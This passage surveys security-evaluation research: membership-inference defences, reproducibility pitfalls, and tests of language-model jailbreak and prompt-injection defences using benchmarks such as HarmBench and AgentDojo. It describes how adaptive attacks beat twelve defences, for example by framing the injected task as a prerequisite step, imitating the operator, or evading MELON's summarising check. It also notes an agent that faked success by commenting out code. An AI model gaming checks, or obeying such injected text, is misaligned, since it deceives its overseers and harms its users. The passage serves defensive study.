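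Their standard attack, called LiRA, trains many networks with and without the target record and notes how confidently each one classifies it. It then compares how likely the real model's score s would be in each case:

(likelihood of s if the record was used) ÷ (likelihood of s if it was not).

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. They tested five kinds of defence with LiRA, or with an attack adapted to the defence where LiRA seemed unsuitable. For self-supervised learning they tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

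| Defence | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Records identified, average with LiRA | Canaries identified, adapted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 89% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 88% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Distillation with synthetic data | 92% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
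| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 91% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

Distillation with synthetic data, which trains a second model on artificial images labelled by the first, had the lowest average leakage in the table but almost the highest for the canaries. Some researchers had argued that the method was private because the artificial images don't look like the real ones.

The last column reflects a better choice of records and, for some defences, a better attack. Aerni and colleagues kept LiRA for RelaxLoss, SELENA and distillation, so the whole increase for those defences comes from measuring exposed records. For HAMP and self-supervised learning, they also needed adaptive attacks.

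HAMP scrambles the model's confidence scores but keeps the order of its answers. This defeats the LiRA attack, which relies on those scores. An adaptive attack ignores the scores and instead submits 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image, recording which ones the model labels correctly, since a model tends to be right more consistently on images it trained on. The adaptive attack almost tripled the average leakage measured for HAMP, before the researchers planted any canaries.

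Self-supervised learning first trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, and uses labels only for a final layer. LiRA tests for memorised labels, so it misses most of what the network has memorised. When Aerni and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were for two copies of an image, the average leakage they detected for MoCo rose from 2.0% to 23.6%. This attack needs access to the network's inner layers, and with access only to the final outputs the figure was 3.6%. Self-supervised learning was not designed mainly as a defence against membership inference, but the researchers included it to show how a standard attack can fail on an unusual kind of training.

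Testers also have to choose canaries to suit the defence. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, and its final model learns about each image only from models that did not train on it. This protects an image that has no close match in the data. But if a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate, models that trained on the mislabelled image will give the near-duplicate the same wrong label, and the final model will learn it from them. The attack identified 13.8% of ordinary mislabelled canaries and 52.7% of those with a near-duplicate. SELENA's designers had thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane".

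The planted canaries are extreme, so these figures don't describe the risk to a typical person. An organisation that wants to know what share of its customers an attacker could identify should still use the average. Aerni and colleagues argue that a low average doesn't matter to someone whose own record leaks, and they ask researchers to say whether they are measuring average risk or the risk to the most vulnerable records.

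The original papers had also compared their defences with weak baselines. DP-SGD, the standard method with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, limits how much any one record can influence each training step and adds random noise. The guarantee is measured by ε, with a smaller ε meaning stronger privacy. Earlier studies ran DP-SGD with enough noise for a meaningful guarantee, typically an ε of 8 or less. None of the papers behind the five defences included a version of DP-SGD with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new defences looked far more useful.

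Those defences offer no privacy guarantee, so Aerni and colleagues did not require one from DP-SGD either. They reduced the noise and added recent improvements to the training method until DP-SGD reached 91% accuracy. Its ε was then above 100 million, too large to guarantee any privacy in practice, but the attack identified only 9.5% of the canaries. In a version with 88% accuracy, the attack identified 2.7%, about a tenth of the share it identified with HAMP at similar accuracy.

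A better attack could raise any of these figures. The researchers knew of no adaptive attack on DP-SGD that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model, but DP-SGD's lead could shrink if someone finds one. DP-SGD also loses its lead at higher accuracy. When the researchers raised its accuracy to almost 92%, the attack identified 63.2% of the canaries, more than it did with SELENA, which was also more accurate.

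## Reproducibility in machine-learning security research, 2022 to 2026

Old data and weak attacks are only two of the ways a security experiment can go wrong. Arp, Quiring and colleagues describe ten common pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), which was published at a leading security conference in 2022.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system will meet in use |
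| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | The model trains on information it would not have in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut that has nothing to do with the task |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune the settings on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers leave out simpler or existing methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The score hides errors that matter in use |
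| Base rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret the score |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss the practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself |

Arp and colleagues include both outdated datasets and non-adaptive attacks in their list. They treat ageing datasets as a kind of data snooping, because people who design a new detector have usually read earlier papers on the same public dataset and so know something about the test data before they begin. This is a problem even if the threat has not changed. Arp and colleagues suggest adding tests on more recent data, and they advise researchers to assume an adaptive attacker in most cases.

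### How common the pitfalls are

The team looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware, network intrusion and vulnerable code. Two reviewers rated each paper independently and then discussed it with a third, who could settle disputes. They counted a pitfall only if it was clear from the paper, its code or its data. The reviewers' ratings agreed well even before the discussions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance).

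Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%, and more than half had an inappropriate threat model. Only 22% of the instances of these pitfalls were discussed in the papers.

Arp and colleagues then surveyed 135 of those authors. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers, and they agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average. All accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, and the average was 2.77. Almost all (92%) thought lab-only evaluation was common in the field, and 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

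The team chose the 30 papers to cover prominent uses of machine learning on varied subjects, so they are not a random sample. The ratings show that a pitfall is present but give little indication of how much it changed a result, so the team ran experiments to measure the effect of several pitfalls.

### A detector that learned where apps came from

AndroZoo is a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this difference ends up with harmless and malicious apps that differ in origin as well as in behaviour.

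Arp and colleagues built two datasets that shared 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to the first dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the second. At least ten scanners had flagged each malicious app. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each dataset, once with the features of Drebin, the detector that had done badly in time-ordered tests, and once with those of another detector, Opseqs.

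| Measure | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Drebin's recall fell by almost 12 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by only 1.4 because ten in every eleven apps were harmless. In 11,000 apps with these proportions, Drebin's errors would rise from about 70 to about 220. A program that labelled every app harmless would be right 91% of the time.

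The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards a "harmless" verdict, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Malware on Google Play may also be harder to detect, but another of the team's experiments suggests this isn't the main explanation. When the harmless and malicious apps both came from the same Chinese store, Drebin's recall was 0.80 for one store and 0.76 for another, lower than for Google Play alone. Chinese malware was easy to detect only when the harmless apps came from somewhere else. These experiments ignored the apps' dates, so even the lower scores are probably too high.

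A simple baseline revealed a similar problem in network data. Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from 13 neural networks, had done well on a two-hour recording of a malware infection in a small network. Arp and colleagues replaced it with a rule that counts packets in ten-second windows and raises an alarm if the number is unusual. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune 88.2%. The recorded attack was so conspicuous, with harmless traffic even seeming to stop when it began, that detecting it is little evidence that a system would catch quieter attacks.

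The team could run these experiments because it could reproduce the systems, and it credits their designers for that. Many other papers can't be checked this way.

### Papers without working code

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 744 machine-learning papers published at the same four conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 (40%) came with code. The researchers spent about eight person-years on the study, much of it trying to run that code. They allowed up to an hour to get each program working and ten hours to train a model, and accepted any result within 5% of the published one.

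Of the programs obtained, 56% did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked some input or gave no output comparable with the paper. The 20% that gave the published result represent about 8% of all 744 papers.

Only 11 programs ran and gave a different result from the one reported, while 59 gave the same one, so these figures do not measure the rate of false results. The usual obstacles to running a program were missing files, poor instructions and software packages that no longer installed. Some of the programs that failed would surely have run if the team had spent more than an hour on them.

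At several conferences, volunteer committees now check the code behind accepted papers. USENIX Security, one of the four conferences Olszewski and colleagues studied, set up its committee in 2020. They found no statistically significant rise in code sharing across the four after that year (p = 0.068), although code the committee had checked seemed to work more often. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), a follow-up by much the same team, covered 2,009 papers from four other conferences and found that 3.9% had reproducible code. Two of those conferences had used committees since 2017. At one, checked code ran significantly more often, while the other did about as well as the two conferences without a committee.

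Even good code stops working as the software it depends on changes. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) tried to re-run a toolkit that certifies the robustness of neural networks. They got 16 of the tests to run, but only after finding old software packages and an older computer with the type of graphics card the original team had used. Of five accuracy figures they compared, three were within one percentage point of the original, but one was 78% instead of 83.27% and another was 28% instead of 35.87%. They see this as a sign of poor reproducibility. However, all their figures are whole percentages, which suggests they may have tested on only 100 images. A sample that small could produce an eight-point gap by chance.

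### One dataset with several contents

Two teams can use the same public data and still run different tests. In *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis*, Holland, Mittal and colleagues (2022) compared the number of connections per class in the original labels of the DARPA 1998 data with the numbers in papers by Khan and colleagues (2007) and Wang and colleagues (2017).

| Source | Normal | Denial of service | Probe | Remote-to-local | User-to-root |
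|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1,157,873 | 1,919,937 | 54,793 | 949 | 48 |
| Khan and colleagues | 878,318 | 308,808 | 15,120 | 3,327 | 39 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,309,598 | 2,152,850 | 89,301 | 14,535 | 436 |

DARPA's dataset stores the traffic and the labels in separate files, so each team has to write its own program to match them. The label files also contain errors, including a connection dated 32 July 1998. The team with the highest count has nine times as many user-to-root connections as the original labels, so a detector's score on that class could depend heavily on which team's version it was tested on.

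CIC-IDS2017 has the same problem, partly because researchers choose different samples from it. The original has 2.27 million harmless flows, while five later papers used between 80,000 and about 454,000. Some also merged or omitted attack types. Sampling can be justified, but readers can't rank two detectors by scores on different samples. The mismatch alone does not show whether either score is too high.

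### Language models that change under the same name

With language models, the system under test can change too. Evertz, Risse and colleagues, in *Chasing Shadows* (2026), reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that used language models for security tasks or tested the models' own security. The papers came from eight leading conferences in security and software engineering. Two of the 15 reviewers rated each paper independently for nine pitfalls:

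- training data from the internet that an attacker may have poisoned;
- labels written by a language model that nobody checked;
- test data that leaked into training;
- training on other models' output, which can degrade a model;
- spurious correlations;
- inputs cut short because they are too long for the model;
- results that depend on the wording of one prompt;
- conclusions about one model drawn from tests on another;
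- too little detail to identify the model.

Every paper had at least one of them, and authors had discussed only 15.7% of the instances. The reviewers' initial agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model used, which was fully present in 73.6% of the papers and discussed in none. A paper may name only "GPT-4", although the provider has released several versions under that name. To test the effect, Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in each model's instructions, told the model not to reveal it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and a later one in 16.1%. Three versions of GPT-4o revealed it in 0.1% to 1.0% of attempts. In a separate test on hate speech, one version of GPT-4 detected 82% of the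 hateful posts and another detected 41%.

Compression had an even larger effect. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The open model CodeLlama 7B, run with the program Ollama, revealed the key in 18.2% of attempts uncompressed and 69.5% when compressed to two bits per weight. With Llama 2 7B, the rate instead fell from 6.1% to 1.6%. Two four-bit versions of CodeLlama from different sources revealed the key in 15.5% and 58.2% of attempts. A paper that names only "CodeLlama 7B" could therefore have reported an attack success rate anywhere from 14% to 70% in this test.

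These were static attacks, the same for every version, so the differences do not show which version would best resist an attacker who adapts.

To measure the effect of leaked test data, Evertz and colleagues trained a model to find vulnerable code and included part of the test set in its training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it almost in proportion. About 65% of the 72 papers had leakage or probably did, but the evidence that it inflated their results is weaker. The team gave seven widely used models the first half of each of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions from a public vulnerability dataset, and no model could complete any of them. A model may still have learned from text it can't recite, but this dataset had probably not leaked into the models' training data.

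Cutting inputs short can also make a score meaningless. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than 512 tokens, the units of text a language model processes. Eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or less, so the line that contains the flaw may be cut from its input.

### Repeatable and wrong

A wrong result can pass a reproducibility check. Olszewski and colleagues count a result as reproduced if a re-run comes within 5% of it. The accuracy first reported for the image defence k-Winners-Take-All could meet that standard, even though a tailored attack later reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Olszewski and colleagues did not check whether code was correct, and they warn that re-running code repeats any errors in it.

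In some recent research, language models find software vulnerabilities and write programs to demonstrate them. Such a program should fail once developers have repaired the software, but in 20 of the 30 checks that Chen (2026) ran on repaired software in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, the program still reported success. In 7 of 19 other checks, it reported success on harmless input. Merely re-running the original demonstrations would not have revealed these problems, because the programs would have reported success as expected.

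| Fault | Does repeating the original test expose it? | What else helps to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code or settings | Yes, because nobody can repeat the test | – |
| A model that changed under the same name | Often, because the number changes | Tests on several named versions |
| Different versions of one dataset | Only if the team uses another version | A comparison of class counts |
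| Leaked test data | No, if the model is the same | Test data newer than the model's training data |
| Outdated dataset | No | Recent data from real use |
| Weak or static attack | No | An attack designed for the defence |

Leaked test data inflates a model's score. Retesting the same model gives exactly the same score, but comparing it with the score of a model that had not seen the test data is unfair.

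A sound result can also be impossible to repeat. About 36% of the papers Olszewski and colleagues examined relied on data that their authors had collected but not made available, and roughly nine in ten of these papers gave no reason for withholding it.

The two kinds of fault also call for different corrections. Missing code gives readers no reason to raise or lower the reported figure. If the attack was too weak, they know the defence's robust accuracy is lower than reported, but not by how much.

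### Which remedies help with both

Releasing the code together with the trained model helps most, because outsiders can then repeat the original test and try a better attack on the same system. Carlini found the one-line bug behind Sabre's reported robustness in its public code. But only 17% of the code releases in the 2023 study included a trained model. Without one, an outsider has to train a substitute, and the designers can object that it differs from theirs. Naming the exact model version and compression is just as useful for repeating the test and trying a better attack.

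For its 2026 security conference, USENIX accepts a paper only if its authors share their code and data or convince the reviewers that they can't. Checks that the code runs and reproduces the results remain optional. A statistics page, *USENIX Security*, lists 142 papers with available code or data in 2024, 99 of which earned a badge for reproduced results. In 2025, when sharing became the default according to secartifacts' *Artifact Evaluation*, the numbers were 394 and 150. The proportion with the badge fell from 70% to 38% because many more authors had to share their code or data.

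Artifact badges are easy to overrate. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the "functional" and "reusable" badges show that code can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. The badge for reproduced results shows that evaluators obtained the same findings, regardless of whether the defence's designers had chosen a strong attack.

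Some remedies make a test easier to repeat but don't correct its flaws. A software container packages a program with everything it needs to run, which protects a test from changes in other software but also preserves the test's mistakes. Holland and colleagues offer a tool, pcapML, that writes the labels into the traffic file so that every team would start from the same connections. Teams that used it on DARPA's data would still be testing on traffic from 1998.

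Fresh data and new adaptive attacks make a result more credible but harder to compare with earlier ones, because each changes the test. Designers can make comparison easier by also reporting results on the old test and by publishing the new data and attack code. Checks with a known answer avoid this trade-off. Both the planted adversarial examples that Zimmermann and colleagues use for image defences and Chen's repaired software are easy to repeat and can expose a test that doesn't work.

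Language models can do some of the work of artifact evaluation. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, built an agent that set up about 28% of the programs that people had managed to run. It used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so current models would probably do better. In one early run, the agent made a program appear to work by commenting out all its code.

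The same team trained a classifier to detect the ten pitfalls described by Arp and colleagues from a paper's text. It was at least 90% accurate for seven of them, although the test covered only about 20 papers. It did little better than guessing on biased parameter selection. The researchers could not train it on sampling bias or data snooping, the two most common pitfalls, because the 30 rated papers did not include enough clear examples both with and without them. A tool like this might flag papers that never mention an adaptive attacker, but someone would still have to attack the defence to find out whether the attack reported in the paper was strong enough.

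## Language-model defences tested on fixed attack prompts, 2023 to 2025

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3.5, developers found that a few extra instructions in a model's prompt could sometimes stop it from leaking information. Attackers learned to cancel those instructions by writing the opposite. Developers then turned to longer protective prompts, special training and separate filters, and many reported that almost no attacks got through.

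Nasr and colleagues found that most designers had tested their defences with a stored set of prompts that had worked on earlier models, a general-purpose attack program that was not adapted to the defence, or both. They cite the documentation for Grok 4, a model from xAI, and for Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, as examples of testing with stored prompts. They consider the state of testing worse than it was in research on adversarial images ten years earlier.

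Many tests of language-model defences on fixed attack prompts use one of two public benchmarks, HarmBench for jailbreaks or AgentDojo for prompt injections. Both were meant to keep growing as people added new attacks.

### How HarmBench scores a jailbreak

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed *HarmBench* to make results comparable. They found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers on automated jailbreaks. The maximum length of the model's reply, which nobody had standardised, could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

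HarmBench is a list of 510 harmful "behaviours" that a public model should refuse, with a fixed procedure for testing them. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background and 110 come with an image. A test has three steps:

1. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts.
2. The model answers each prompt with up to 512 tokens, always choosing the likeliest next token.
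3. A classifier decides whether the answer shows the behaviour.

For a behaviour y and prompts x₁ to x_N, the score is

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is 1 if the classifier counts it as a success and 0 if not. An answer counts if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if it did it badly. Otherwise a less capable model would look safer than it is.

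The usual classifier is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose. They first tested several classifiers on awkward cases, such as an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies. Many of the classifiers from earlier papers got these cases wrong.

HarmBench fixes the harmful goals but leaves the wording of the prompts to the attack method, so a tester can add an attack designed for a new defence. Many testers run only existing methods. The best known is GCG, which adds a short string of tokens to a request and uses gradients to choose replacement tokens that make the model more likely to comply. Running GCG unchanged on a defended model repeats the mistake of running PGD on image defences without adapting it.

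Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. They also trained their own model to resist GCG, updating the attack prompts throughout training. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had resisted attacks well. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including two in which another language model writes the prompts.

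The benchmark's rules forbid designers to tune a defence on its 410 test behaviours, and set aside another 100 for development, but they allow training against a particular attack method. If the designers used GCG in training, a low GCG score is therefore weak evidence that the defence resists other attacks, just as one-step adversarial training protected image classifiers mainly against one-step attacks.

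### How AgentDojo scores a prompt injection

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that read email or transfer money. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings for agents: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of ordinary user tasks and a list of attack goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting:

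(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

For example, a user might ask the agent how many appointments there are today, while the calendar contains hidden instructions to send a security code to a stranger. The tester puts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in an email or on a web page. An ordinary program then checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the code. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

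AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite an attack, and the share in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The strongest stock attack is a short, general message telling the agent it must do something else first. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the model and the user by name. Calling GPT-4o by another model's name cut the rate to about 24%, so even a small mismatch between attack and target can make a model look much safer. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

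Debenedetti and colleagues also tried several defences against their strongest attack. One, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text. It worked reasonably well against this attack, but they doubted that it would survive an adaptive one. They wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark", since it is easy to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack.

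The benchmark nevertheless came with ready-made attacks, and designers of later defences used them. The task list has grown since 2024, to over 900 pairs according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The added pairs cover more situations, but a tester who puts an old attack message into a new email is still testing an old attack.

### Why stored prompts age

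Developers can train new models to resist published attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's stock attack on 80 test cases with no added defence. It succeeded in 35% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, 30% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on GPT-5 Mini.

The stock attack succeeded in 0% of cases on GPT-5 Mini, both undefended and with each of seven added defences. The designer of any of these defences could therefore have reported a perfect result, even though the defence made no difference on this test. A search program that adapted its attacks to the target succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model.

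Designers train filters on collections of known attack prompts. If the test prompts come from the same collections or closely resemble them, the test mostly measures how well the filter recognises familiar prompts. KDD'99 had a similar problem, because copies of the same record appeared in both the training and test data.

A static attack can also use new prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test in which Google DeepMind optimised new attack texts against an undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. The paper correctly labels this test non-adaptive.

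### The hijacking test of January 2025

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much the choice of attack matters. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests on agents that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version was one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks, and much more resistant than the previous version.

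Testers from the institute and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace, then measured them on workspace tasks they had not used. The strongest stock attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, so the new attack's success was not limited to the tasks used to develop it. It also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker would not need to know much about where the agent was working.

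The institute also added attack goals that AgentDojo lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and the agents it tested often carried them out. Its modified version of the benchmark, *agentdojo inspect*, corrects some bugs and leaves out some poor-quality tasks.

AgentDojo normally tries each attack once, but a language model may respond differently each time it reads the same text. In a third experiment, CAISI tried five attack goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Repetition matters most for attacks that seldom work. If an attack has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

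In March 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* reported a test of eight added defences, rather than of a model's built-in resistance. Adaptive attacks designed for each defence broke all eight.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The largest re-test of this period, *The Attacker Moves Second*, covered twelve defences in four families. Nasr and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026.

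| Family | Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
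| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Same | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Same | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Same, as a commercial Google service | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text disrupts a hidden task | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
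| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 95% |

The filters' figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, and MELON's is for Llama 3.3 70B.

All the attacks repeat four steps: propose an attack text, score the result, select the most promising attempts and use them to update the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

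- **Gradient search.** They ran GCG against RPO only, and it succeeded 96% of the time. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't adjust them slightly as with pixels.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Training then rewards whatever worked. For each case there were 32 sessions, and the attacking model also received the part of the defence's paper that explains its method.
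- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, a second model grades them from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. It could query the target up to 800 times per case.
- **People.** More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attackers had different levels of access. GCG needs access to the model's internals, while the search program had access to the filters' confidence scores. The competitors could see the agent's reasoning and tool use but were not told which defence, if any, was in place. Nasr and colleagues assume every attacker has plenty of computing power.

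### What the paired figures show

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on injections that follow fixed templates reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 14.7% to 1.9%. On the 80 cases that Nasr and colleagues used, the stock attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original model and 5% against the trained one, while the search program succeeded 100% and 96% of the time. The benefit of the training was therefore 30 percentage points against the stock attack but only four against the search program. The training did slow the attacker a little, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

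The paper's headline success rates against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are as low as 1% for a stock attack and above 95% for a search. In the detailed results, the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign's model, which resisted the stock attack even without Spotlighting. Results for other models give a better idea of what each defence added.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed by Gemini without an attack |
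|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, Spotlighting did almost nothing to stop even the fixed attack prompts, so a test using only those prompts would have revealed its weakness. Such a test was most misleading for PIGuard and MELON, which blocked all of the fixed prompts.

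GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception to the paper's conclusion. The search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. Chance may explain part of this gap, because Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per case and say results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget would produce high success rates on this model too, but did not test this.

The successful attacks did not need new techniques. One attack on prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request, which is how the defence works, does not help against this attack because the agent is still trying to fulfil that request. Several attacks on StruQ were written to look like instructions from the system's operator.

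MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the text it has read. If the agent tries to use the same tools both times, MELON flags the text as containing an injection. With no information about the defence, the search program got past it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B by finding texts that happened to work only in the first run. When given MELON's design, the program wrote texts instructing the agent to behave differently if it was summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time.

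Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attacker found wording that passed this check but redefined the user's task, so a program meant to classify messages by sentiment sorted them into spam and normal mail instead.

### People against the search program

The competition had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, and the competitors beat all of them. They earned more points for shorter attacks, which encouraged them to keep refining what worked. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

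Human competitors and the search program attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The program succeeded on 69% of them and the competitors collectively on 100%. This comparison favours the competitors, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination while the program had one run. Three competitors tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

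A tester who used only the search program would therefore have judged nearly a third of these combinations secure, although someone in the competition could break each of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers exactly which defences are in place, and that academics who design a defence spend some time attacking it by hand.

### What the success rates leave out

The twelve results are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly used each defence's original benchmark, and they chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 71% of the time against PIGuard, but the first figure is for harmful requests and the second is for hijacked agents, so they do not show that PIGuard is the stronger defence.

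The stock attack also had only one attempt per case, while the search had up to 800, so some of the increase between the paired figures may come from repetition rather than from adapting to the defence. The CAISI experiment showed that repetition alone can matter, but it probably explains only a small part of the increase here, because the search usually succeeded quickly. When the search succeeded on Gemini, it took a median of 14 queries with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

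Although the threat model set no limit on effort, most successful searches took fewer than 100 queries. Few real attackers would find that difficult unless someone blocked them, which weakens the objection that an attacker with unlimited resources can break any defence.

Automatic grading is another source of error. During the attack on StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers guarded against this with manual checks. The competition's automatic checks also made mistakes, and human judges had to settle appeals.

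Nasr and colleagues showed that twelve well-known defences failed, but not that every kind of defence must fail. They left out systems that plan which tools to use before reading any untrusted text, because injected text can't change the plan and most of the chosen attacks would have been certain to fail. One such defence, a tool filter, had cut the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest attack on GPT-4o to 7.5%. However, an agent can't always plan ahead, and in 17% of AgentDojo's cases the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack.

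### Can a filter still stop casual attackers?

A company might still want a filter that experts can get past if it stops everyone else. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are easy to add and can block unsophisticated attackers, and call them useful but limited.

The stock attack is a reasonable test of what happens when someone copies an old prompt. On Gemini, PIGuard stopped it completely and Protect AI halved its success rate, but PromptGuard and Model Armor made almost no difference. The two filters that helped also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, because they mistook harmless text for attacks.

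The competition offers no clear evidence that filters stop the average attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Competitors who had found a working attack often resubmitted shorter versions of it, so these rates partly reflect resubmissions. Casual attackers can also copy an expert's published attack, so a filter that stops them today may not do so for long.

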